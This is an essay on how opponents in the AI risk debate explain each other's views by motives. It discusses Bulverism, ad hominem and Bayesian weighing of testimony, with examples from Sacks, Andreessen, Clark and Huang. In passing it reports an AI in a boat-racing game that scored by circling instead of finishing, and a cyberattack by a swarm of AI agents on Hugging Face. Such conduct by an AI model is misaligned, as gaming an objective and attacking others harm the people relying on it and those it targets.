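# Explaining opponents' views on AI by anxiety, greed or career: when a motive is evidence and when it is not

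## The motives each side attributes to the other

A motive explanation explains why someone holds or states a view by citing a wish, a fear, an interest or a career instead of the person's reasons. Such explanations are common in the public dispute about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some say that people who warn that AI could destroy humanity are anxious, live off donations or are selling something. Others say that people who want AI built faster are protecting their shares or enjoy the risk. Few voters or legislators can check the technical arguments themselves, and it is quicker to judge the speaker.

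### What the two sides claim

The doom view (the label implies no judgement) is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. People often state this forecast as a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, at the AI company Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. People who hold the doom view give great weight to a loss that nobody could undo, and many add that private companies have no right to take such a risk on everyone's behalf. They want AI development to slow down under outside supervision, though they differ on how far. Anthropic's chief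 executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a moderate version in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and wants to keep building it, but with independent evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

Accelerationists hold that AI should be developed at least as fast as it is now, with few new restrictions. A prominent accelerationist, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, forecasts that AI's long-term effects will be overwhelmingly good in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, says that the United States is in a race and that only China could beat it, as Nolan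 (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Accelerationists also believe that delay loses lives as well as money. Andreessen wrote that impeding AI "is a form of murder", as 404 Media reported in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*. Accelerationists therefore want government to stay out of the way. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) names bad government policy as the main threat to startups, and Sacks objects in particular to a patchwork of differing state laws.

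Each view is therefore a bundle of a forecast, a set of values and a policy, and people do not always take the whole bundle. Some researchers at the leading companies share the forecast of the doom view and carry on regardless, because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The essayist Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, expects AI to cause hundreds of thousands of deaths even if everything promised for it comes true, and would still side with the accelerationists. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that campaigns for faster technological progress.)

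### The stock explanations

Marc Andreessen, a critic of the doom view, has attributed both anxiety and greed to his opponents. In June 2023 he said that he had written an essay defending AI because Washington had become hysterical (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In spring 2026, organisers in Berkeley advertised a free month-long residency, planned for July, for people who would make videos about the dangers of AI (Gazetteer SF, *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*). Andreessen replied with a remark about a "Berkeley lifestyle grift", meaning that the leaders of the movement live comfortably on other people's money.

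The advertising explanation is that warnings about AI promote it, since calling it "so powerful it could kill us" also calls it powerful. Stauffer (2026) raised this possibility in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, though her headline poses it as a question. The complaint about distraction tends to come from people who distrust large companies. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, want a publicly run alternative to corporate AI, and they warn that talk of apocalypse can draw attention away from racist policing, biased hiring software and other existing harms.

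Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or firm shapes rules to serve itself, for example by shutting out competitors. Both left and right accuse AI companies of it. Schneier and Sanders observed in 2023 that the rules the heads of OpenAI and Meta were requesting would be expensive to follow, and so would probably protect the leading companies from startups. Two years later, Sacks accused Anthropic of the same thing in a post that Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

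Critics of accelerationists usually suspect them of being motivated by equity, a share in a company's value. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, presents the firm's tens of millions of dollars in political spending alongside a survey of 18 of its investments. Other critics think money is the smaller motive. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access to power, and cites how offended they were that President Biden would not meet them. Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, likewise describes technology optimists' visions of the future as a means to power and control.

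Explanations that appeal only to career or only to thrill-seeking are harder to find. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes close to a career explanation. He predicts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic, paid a fifth as much as the staff around them, would sooner or later apply for jobs there. He is writing about people meant to check a company, not about accelerationists, but the same incentive would affect anyone who hopes to be hired by a leading AI company. The nearest example of a thrill-seeking explanation is Clarke's description of how accelerationists come across, which is closer to a charge of callousness.

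| View explained | Motive | The explanation in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | Anxiety | The fear came first and the arguments afterwards | Andreessen, June 2023, on a "hysterical freakout" in Washington, as reported by Shin |
| Doom | Salaries and donations | Warning about AI pays the rent | Andreessen, spring 2026: "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", quoted by Clarke |
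| Doom | Advertising | A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one | Stauffer, 10 September 2026: "Real Threat or PR Stunt?" |
| Doom | Distraction | Far-off catastrophe takes attention from present harms | Schneier and Sanders, October 2023, on fears that "strategically distract" |
| Doom | Regulatory capture | Frightened legislators write rules that suit the big firms | Sacks, 14 October 2025, on Anthropic's "regulatory capture strategy", as reported by Pietsch |
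| Acceleration | Equity | Restrictions would lower the value of the speaker's holdings | Johnston, 8 January 2026, on Andreessen Horowitz's investments |
| Acceleration | Ambition | Speed brings influence and a place in history | Masnick, 29 June 2026: "Always About Access & Power" |
| Acceleration | Career | Nobody offends a future employer | Karpf, 17 September 2026, on evaluators who would want jobs at Anthropic |
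| Acceleration | Thrill | The speaker likes speed and does not mind the danger | Clarke, spring 2026: "vaguely psychopathic" |

### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

The capture charge in the table comes from an exchange in which each side attributed motives to the other. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are a pile of clothes on a chair, but when humanity does the same, it finds real creatures. Clark's reasons for fear were that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew that it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors. He also recalled a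 2016 experiment in which an AI playing a boat-racing game never finished the course because it could score more by circling, crashing and setting itself on fire. He recommended listening to the public's worries and making AI companies publish more data.

In the speech, Clark also explains other people's views by their motives. He said that many people "desperately want to believe" that the creatures are only a pile of clothes, and that some are spending huge sums to persuade the public of this.

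Sacks answered on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, quotes the next sentence, in which Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had been the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from AI developers, and it had opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years.

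Others soon joined the quarrel, which Nolan covered through its first week. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and mentioned that his firm had invested in it. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" whose members were angry about their lost influence. On 21 October Amodei published a statement to correct what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies.

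### September 2026

Talk of motives surged in September 2026 because, within a week, people inside the AI industry said publicly that their own work might kill everyone, and the president of the United States called it a hoax. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Expecting people to question his motives, he wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt", in a note quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026). Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay, which argued for a slower pace because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. Sam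 Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The heads of rival companies were now asking for limits on their own industry, and on Monday 14 September Trump asked when in the history of business an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

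Commentators offered more detailed explanations for the warnings about AI. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming midterm elections and to competition from open-source AI. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, saw a familiar tactic of stoking fear and then handing money and power to the right people. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, wondered whether the warnings were a scheme for control. Trump's opponents also offered explanations for his position. Basu's own view was that the president had come to see the AI boom as his, and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. The argument continued in November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation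 and the voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them.

### Sincerity, reliability and truth

People who explain a view by a motive seldom say what they want the explanation to prove. They may be questioning the speaker's sincerity, meaning whether he believes what he says. They may be questioning his reliability, meaning whether he would probably have reached a different view had the facts been different. Or they may be questioning the truth of the claim, which does not depend on who makes it.

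Andreessen's remark about Berkeley attacks two of these targets. He divides his opponents into an "inner party", which he says runs the grift, and an "outer party" of young people "who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". He accuses the first group of insincerity and describes the second as sincere but misled. Trump's word "hoax" attacks both the truth of a story and the sincerity of the people telling it, since a hoax is a false story that they know is false. Calling opponents anxious does not accuse them of dishonesty, because anxious people mean what they say. The same is true of Clark's claim that his opponents desperately want to believe in the pile of clothes.

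Karpf separates Amodei's sincerity, Anthropic's incentives and the reality of the danger more carefully than most. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but is skeptical about what happens to good intentions in a company that is winning a commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He notes that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He does not conclude from this that the danger is imaginary, and he agrees with Amodei that a race driven by commercial incentives makes serious harm more likely.

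A reply can miss the other side's point, just as an accusation can. Coxon and Hubinger both insisted that people at the AI companies "earnestly believe" in the danger. That answers someone who suspects a publicity stunt, but it doesn't address Duncan's complaint that the community many of these people come from has a history of salvation stories and bad judgement. He can accept that they are sincere and trust them no more than before.

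Sincerity, reliability and truth do not always go together in ordinary life either. A salesman may privately think his product is junk and be wrong, so that his insincere pitch is true. A hypochondriac is sincere but unreliable, and is sometimes ill. A careful and honest forecaster can still be mistaken. It therefore takes a further argument to get from a speaker's motive to a conclusion about his claim.

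It also matters whether the explanation is about a person's forecast, policy or values. The truth of a forecast depends on what AI systems will do. A policy should be judged by whether it would work and what its downsides would be, and values by whether the trade-offs behind them are defensible. Explanations by anxiety mostly concern the forecast, explanations by thrill concern the values, and the charge of regulatory capture mainly concerns the policy. For example, a company could correctly foresee a disaster and still ask for rules that would ruin its competitors.

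## Explaining an error before showing that there is one

Three common misuses of motive explanations have names. Bulverism is assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where the belief came from. A circumstantial ad hominem is attacking a claim by pointing to the speaker's interests or situation.

Bulverism, the genetic fallacy and the circumstantial ad hominem can occur in a single remark, but they go wrong at different points. Suppose a researcher at an AI company says that AI could kill everyone. A Bulverist replies that she only thinks so because she is anxious. He has assumed that she is wrong and uses her anxiety to explain the mistake. A second critic argues that her claim is false because she got the idea from science fiction. He commits the genetic fallacy by treating the belief's origin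 as proof that it is false. A third rejects her claim because her employer would profit from strict safety rules. This is a circumstantial ad hominem, which is harder to assess because "rejecting" a claim can mean calling it false or merely declining to take her word for it.

### Lewis and Ezekiel Bulver

C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and popular defender of Christianity, published the first version of his essay "Bulverism" in the magazine *Time and Tide* on 29 March 1941. He revised it for a talk to the Oxford Socratic Club on 7 February 1944, and the club printed it that June, according to Smilde's *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings* (2008).

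Lewis was annoyed by followers of Freud and Marx who explained opinions instead of answering them. *Evading The Issue* (Carson, 1984) quotes his two examples. When people call Elizabeth I a great queen, the Freudian replies that they all have a mother-complex. When people call economic freedom good, the Marxist replies that they belong to the class it makes richer. Neither reply addresses Elizabeth's reign or the effects of economic freedom.

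Lewis gave the method an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, in a passage that the website Futility Closet reprints. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy realises that "refutation is no necessary part of argument" and goes on to a great career. The father may well have spoken out of male stubbornness, but his claim about triangles is true whatever his motive.

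In the same passage, Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to check the sum. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, because they might then explain the mistake.

Lewis also distinguishes causes from reasons. Every belief has causes, he says, but a reason is a special kind of cause. A reader's comment under Dickieson's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* quotes his summary of Bulverism as an attempt to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes. Lewis later built a larger argument on this distinction in a chapter of his book *Miracles*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised. She mainly objected, as *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) explains, that the two kinds of explanation do not compete. "He cried out because it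 hurt him" gives a cause, while "It must have hurt him, because he cried out" gives grounds for a conclusion. Lewis rewrote the chapter in response.

Anscombe's objection strengthens the case against Bulverism. If a belief can have both causes and reasons, finding a cause for someone's belief does not show that they lack good reasons for it. A researcher may have taken up AI safety because she has always been a worrier, and may since have collected excellent evidence for her concerns.

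Lewis's other complaint was that the method works equally well against the person using it. Critics of Christianity said that comfortable clergymen had every motive to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. Lewis agreed, but answered that modern people have every motive to hope that nobody will judge them after death. Both sides can go on like this forever. In the dispute about AI, one side can call the other's fear hysteria, and the other can call that side's calm wishful thinking. They can make these accusations whether or not AI is dangerous, so neither accusation helps anyone find out whether it is.

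The bank balance is a convenient example, though, because anybody can check a sum. Few people can check a forecast about AI, and researchers who have spent years on the subject disagree. Lewis says that examining his psychology could never settle whether his belief was wishful thinking. But a friend who could not see the accounts but knew that Lewis had overestimated his balance ten times would be sensible to doubt him the eleventh time. Lewis's rule that one must first show that a man is wrong is a good rule for people who can do so, but it gives little guidance to those who have to decide whom to trust.

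### Huang's "ulterior reasons"

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the AI industry and so gains when the industry grows. In September 2026, soon after President Trump called the danger a hoax, Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said the claims about the end of the world made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He added, "I don't know what their motives are." Hong (2026) reported the remarks in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

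Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI is not going to end the world.
2. People who build AI say that it might.
3. Since what they say makes no sense, the evidence cannot be what leads them to say it.
4. So they must have some ulterior motive.

A listener may then add a fifth step, that nobody needs to take the warnings seriously because the people giving them have ulterior motives. This makes the argument circular. Huang has no separate evidence of a motive, such as a leaked memo, and says he does not know what the motive is. He infers one from the third step, which depends on the first. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone would not find the warnings strange, and so would have no reason to look for an ulterior motive. The motive therefore cannot support the first step, because only someone who already accepts that step has grounds to believe in the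 motive.

The fourth step would not follow even if the first were true, because the people building AI could be honestly mistaken about the danger.

Huang stressed that the warnings come from "the people who are doing it", so, read more charitably, perhaps he could not understand why people would build something they think might kill everyone. That is a fair question. Hitchcock (2006), in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, defends such challenges, which logicians call *tu quoque* ("you too"). They reasonably require a speaker to explain an apparent conflict between his words and his actions, though the conflict does not show that his words are false. People inside the AI companies usually answer that a competitor would move faster, which may be a poor excuse but requires no hidden motive. The question also does not apply to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic.

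Huang has suggested several motives at other times. In January 2026 he said that chief executives were "advocating for themselves" (Slashdot, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*). In May he said that some of them had a "God complex" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). He has also hinted that some of the talk is meant to win business for the cybersecurity industry (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). These suggestions do not contradict each other, since different people can have different motives. But the motive he suggested changed from month to month while his verdict on the warnings stayed the same, which suggests that he reached the verdict first.

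Huang also gave arguments that do not depend on anyone's motives. He told CBS that the safety concerns were legitimate, but that safety is mainly an engineering problem and AI companies should put their engineers to work on it. He also argued that governments should hold companies to existing laws before rushing to write new ones. Two days after Hong's report, Scribner covered an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science", that the people making such predictions had a horrible track record, and that the predictions might frighten young people out of going to college.

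These arguments deserve their own answers. Huang is right that nobody calculated the 10%, since Hinton has called estimates like his a "wild guess", but nobody calculated Huang's 0% either, though it covers only the period to 2030. People can look up past predictions and count how many came true. The harm to students is a reason to speak carefully, but it would be just as real if the predictions were true. The argument from existing law is the most useful for policy, because a legislator can test it by checking which dangerous acts are still legal and whether a penalty after the event would come in time.

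In the same interview, Huang said that if the AI companies insist that nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). Here he accepts the warnings for the sake of argument and draws a consequence from them. This is an ad hominem argument in the original meaning of the term. Hitchcock traces that meaning back to Aristotle and quotes John Locke's 1689 definition of it as pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". For most of its history the phrase had nothing to do with insults. Such an argument proves nothing to people who do not share the opponent's premises, but it is a good way to find out whether the opponent will stand by them.

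### The same reasoning aimed at Huang

Huang's opponents argue in the same way about him. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic, and that it was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. A reader of Slashdot, a technology news site, translated this as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money." The comment was a joke, and other readers voted it one of the funniest, but it has the form of Bulverism. Huang had made a factual claim, that pessimism reduces spending on safety, and the commenter responded with a motive without asking whether the claim was true. Unlike Huang, the commenter did not have to guess at the motive, because Nvidia's interest in selling chips is public knowledge. But pointing to a known motive still does not test the claim.

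The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* asks whether Huang is right about jobs "or just talking his book", investors' slang for praising what one already owns. The word "or" is misleading, because he could be doing both.

Jack Clark's remark that many people "desperately want to believe" AI is as harmless as a pile of clothes resembles Huang's "ulterior reasons" more closely. If AI were harmless, people could believe so because of the evidence, and their desires would not be needed to explain the belief. Clark's explanation therefore appeals only to listeners who already agree with him that AI is not harmless. Like Huang, he also gave arguments that do not depend on what his opponents want, such as the boat-racing experiment.

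### When the origin of a belief matters

Some philosophers think textbooks are too quick to condemn arguments from motives and origins. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, begins with a case where the textbooks are right. A politician takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Concluding from this that her position is wrong would be a fallacy. If the position instead costs her donations, people may admire her courage, but concluding that she is right would be equally fallacious.

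Klement then points out that the origin of a belief sometimes does bear on its truth. If a person with good eyesight believes that a cat is on the mat because he saw it there in daylight from a few feet away, the belief is probably true. The argument has this form:

- A person believes a claim.
- The belief came from a certain process.
- That process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.
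- So the claim is probably true.

A negative version is possible, but it needs a stronger premise than people usually notice. The process has to be what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. A teenager who believes the opposite of whatever his parents believe might be an example, if his parents are sensible. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, which is not enough. The same is true of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers questions at random and so still gets half of all yes-or-no questions right.

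Most explanations of opponents' views on AI are missing a premise. To get from "they are anxious" to "they are wrong", a critic would have to show that anxious people's forecasts are usually false. If he shows only that such people would have been afraid whatever the facts were, he has shown that their fear is not evidence of danger. Someone making a debunking argument tries to show this kind of thing, that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not respond to the truth. The probability of danger then depends on the remaining evidence.

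Half is the right figure for an eight-ball, but not for every claim. Klement mentions in passing that trusting an astrologer's very detailed predictions might count as anti-reliable. This is because detailed predictions can fail in many ways, whoever makes them. So whatever the forecaster's motives, a forecast that AI will kill everyone in a particular year by a particular method starts out improbable, as does a forecast that AI will cure a particular list of diseases by a particular date.

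Klement finds another proper use for motive explanations, which is to answer people who treat a belief as evidence for itself. Someone might argue that many researchers at the leading AI companies are frightened, and that the best explanation is that they have seen something frightening. This argument relies on a claim about what caused their belief, so a critic may reasonably propose a different cause, such as a social circle in which everyone is afraid. If the critic's explanation is better, the argument fails. Similarly, if an accelerationist argues that Huang knows the industry better than almost anyone, and that his calm must therefore reflect the facts, a critic can reply that his calm comes from his interest in selling chips. A successful reply of this kind removes one argument for a claim but does not show that the claim is false.

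Klement compares this to watching a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store. An observer would expect him to buy something, until she noticed his ski mask and pistol. New facts about the circumstances can overturn a reasonable inference. Klement says a mathematician's confidence in her own proof is normally good evidence that it works, but weaker evidence if she finished it under pressure to publish.

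### Trusting the speaker

Hitchcock goes further than Klement and denies that there is any ad hominem fallacy. He adopts the philosopher Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is common in real arguments and tends to deceive people. He grants that it would be a mistake to treat bias as proof that a position is wrong, but claims that, on a fair reading, real people who allege bias are not making that mistake.

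One of Hitchcock's examples comes from a Canadian newspaper in March 2006. An executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote a letter attacking the actress Brigitte Bardot, who opposed the seal hunt. The next day another reader replied sarcastically that nobody would accuse the executive of defending the hunt to protect his industry's profits. Hitchcock observes that the reader opposed the hunt on other grounds and mentioned the profits only to damage the executive's credentials.

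Hitchcock's second example is less convincing. At a talk in 2005, a climate scientist claimed on a slide that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock asked what the audience was supposed to conclude, and the scientist replied that the critics were not interested in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested by email that such remarks usually serve as a warning to examine an argument carefully, and the scientist answered "Exactly!" This was a much weaker claim than his first answer. Two examples are also little evidence for a claim about how people argue in general, and some listeners surely do infer "it is false" from "he profits from this".

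Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote several books on the subject, took a position between Hitchcock and the textbooks. He held that ad hominem arguments can be reasonable or fallacious, depending on the kind of conversation and on what the critic concludes. A charge of bias can justify giving a speaker's word less weight. The charge matters most when the speaker has presented himself as impartial, since people already expect a salesman to favour his own product.

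Walton and Hitchcock disagreed about a joke in the Canadian parliament in 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said that a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. George Hees, an opposition member, answered that he had bought the plane for the government and knew it could make the trip with proper stops. Trudeau said it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. Walton read this as an argument that nobody should take Hees seriously, because he drank. Hitchcock thinks Trudeau was not reasoning at all, only changing the subject to avoid admitting that Hees was right. Bulverism often works this way too. Lewis accused the Bulverist of distracting his opponent from the real issue, and a distraction can succeed without any invalid inference. The blog post *Ad Hominem* (2007) therefore accepts Hitchcock's conclusion in the strictest sense of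 "fallacy", but sees good grounds for still using the word in a looser sense.

All of these philosophers would agree that a speaker's motive doesn't logically imply that his claim is true or false. But it may be a reason for listeners to rely on him less. How much this matters depends on what he is asking them to take on trust. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony, which people accept on someone's word, from arguments, which they can examine for themselves. A known liar's argument may be sound even though his testimony is worth little. In another paper, *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Hitchcock similarly distinguishes doubting a statement made on somebody's say-so from answering an argument.

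For most people who hear them, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and Huang's 0% are testimony. It is reasonable to ask what either man stands to gain, and whether he would have said the same if the facts were different (the likelihood ratio expresses this as a number). By contrast, anyone can look up what the AI did in the boat-racing experiment. A lawyer can also investigate whether existing law is sufficient without knowing who raised the question or why.

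## When a speaker's motive is evidence

Ad hominem arguments are "bad logic, but good (Bayesian) statistics", according to John D. Cook's *Bad logic, but good statistics* (2011). Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which people should revise as evidence comes in. An unreliable person's statement may be true, but it is more likely to be false than a reliable person's. A patient who knows only that one adviser is a doctor and the other an accountant should prefer the doctor's medical advice, although the accountant may be right. Cook treats such a judgment as a first guess, which better information should correct.

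His point applies to testimony, not to arguments that listeners can check. When a doctor says that a drug is safe and gives no reasons, how much listeners should trust her depends on what else might have led her to say it, such as a payment from the manufacturer.

### What a warning is worth

Under Bayes's rule, a listener takes the odds he gave a claim beforehand and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, which means odds of 1 to 9. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) He then hears a warning from a disinterested expert, who would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4:

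1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

Now suppose that the warning comes from someone who profits from alarm. He would warn with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not, so the ratio is only about 1.2:

1/9 × 1.19 = 1.19/9, which is a probability of about 12%.

The man who profits from alarm is less likely than the expert to miss a real danger, but his warning is weak evidence because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger. In 1,000 situations like this one, 100 of them dangerous, he would give 815 warnings, and 720 of those would be false alarms. It would take warnings from about eight people like him, each judging independently, to provide as much evidence as one warning from a disinterested expert.

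The next table adds a speaker who profits from calm, with the same numbers reversed. It assumes that everyone either warns or reassures.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's probability of danger after a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Profits from alarm | 0.95 | 0.8 | 12% | 2.7% |
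| Profits from calm | 0.2 | 0.05 | 31% | 8.6% |

A speaker's motive brings the evidential value of their claim closer to zero, but it doesn't make the claim evidence for the opposite. A warning from someone who profits from alarm should still leave a listener slightly more worried than before. It would be a reason for calm only if the speaker warned more often when there was no danger than when there was, and wanting money gives them no reason to do that.

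This is easy to get wrong because learning about a motive often does lower a listener's estimate. Suppose a listener starts at 10% and rises to 31% because he thinks a warning comes from a disinterested expert. When he finds out who was paying the speaker, he should drop to 12%, because he gave the warning too much weight. He should stop there, slightly above where he started.

The same speaker's reassurance would be strong evidence. If the man who profits from alarm said there was nothing to worry about, the listener's estimate should fall to 2.7%, as it would if the disinterested expert had said it, though the exact match comes from the numbers chosen. Likewise, a warning from someone who profits from calm is as strong evidence as the expert's warning, while his reassurance barely changes the estimate. Jensen Huang, who sells chips to the AI industry, is in roughly this position. His "0%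 chance" should reassure people only a little, but they should take it seriously if he ever says he is frightened.

It is harder to tell which statements serve the interests of the heads of AI companies. Alarm about AI may benefit them by making their products sound powerful or leading to rules that shut out competitors, but it may also lead to rules that cost them money. A critic who wants to discount what they say has to decide beforehand whether alarm or calm benefits them more. Otherwise he can attribute both their warnings and their reassurances to self-interest, and nothing they say could ever count as evidence.

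The listener also needs some idea of how strong the motive is, because knowing only that the man profits from alarm doesn't establish how likely he is to give a false one. If that probability were 0.4 instead of 0.8, his warning would raise the listener's estimate to 21%.

### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the discussion website LessWrong and holds the doom view, explained how arguments differ from testimony. In his example, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener, Arthur, gives Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. Arthur then asks both for a full technical case with references. The two cases are equally good, and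 the references check out. If Arthur knows enough to follow the arguments, Barry's fame now gives his claim a small advantage at most.

One fact screens off another when, once the first is known, the second adds no information. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery with probability 90% when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the probability of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Once they know the sprinkler is on, they should say 90% whether or not it is night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

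Yudkowsky thinks that truth, arguments and expert belief ideally form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have seen those arguments. A listener who knows only what the experts believe can infer that good arguments probably exist. One who has the arguments themselves no longer needs that inference:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

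A speaker's motive matters to a listener because it might explain why the speaker would make a claim without good grounds. Once the listener has examined the grounds, the motive no longer matters. For example, anyone who has checked a proof can ignore its author's wish to be famous.

Yudkowsky admits that this is never quite true in practice. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and a listener cannot make up for that by studying the evidence the speaker mentioned. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuition that comes only from decades of experience. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people give are often "only a small fraction of what convinced someone". Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually err by trusting authority too much.

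A more serious limit is that many listeners cannot follow the argument. Yudkowsky says that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to such listeners, who go back to judging the speaker. They do not always notice that they are doing this. Another reader, commenting 17 years later, observed that popular cranks do well in debates because their audiences wrongly think they understand enough to judge. A voter who finds a technical argument about AI convincing may be responding to the speaker's confidence.

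Outsiders depend on a speaker in a different way when the data is private. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, distinguish a source whose endorsement is itself the evidence from a source who passes evidence on. A doctor who understands a blood test still has to trust the laboratory not to have mixed up the samples. Similarly, when an AI company describes how an unreleased model behaved in its own tests, outsiders can judge whether the behaviour is alarming, but they have to trust the company to have run the tests properly and reported all of them. The company's interests matter when judging whether it did so, however good its reasoning is.

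### Arguments chosen to persuade

A speaker can also mislead people who can check everything he tells them. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. He must tell the truth, but he need not say everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. If the buyer cannot look at the box himself, he cannot take into account the signs that the arguer left out.

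In a companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compares the clever arguer with a curious inquirer who studies the signs before writing down a probability. The inquirer's probability depends on the boxes, but the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid him more.

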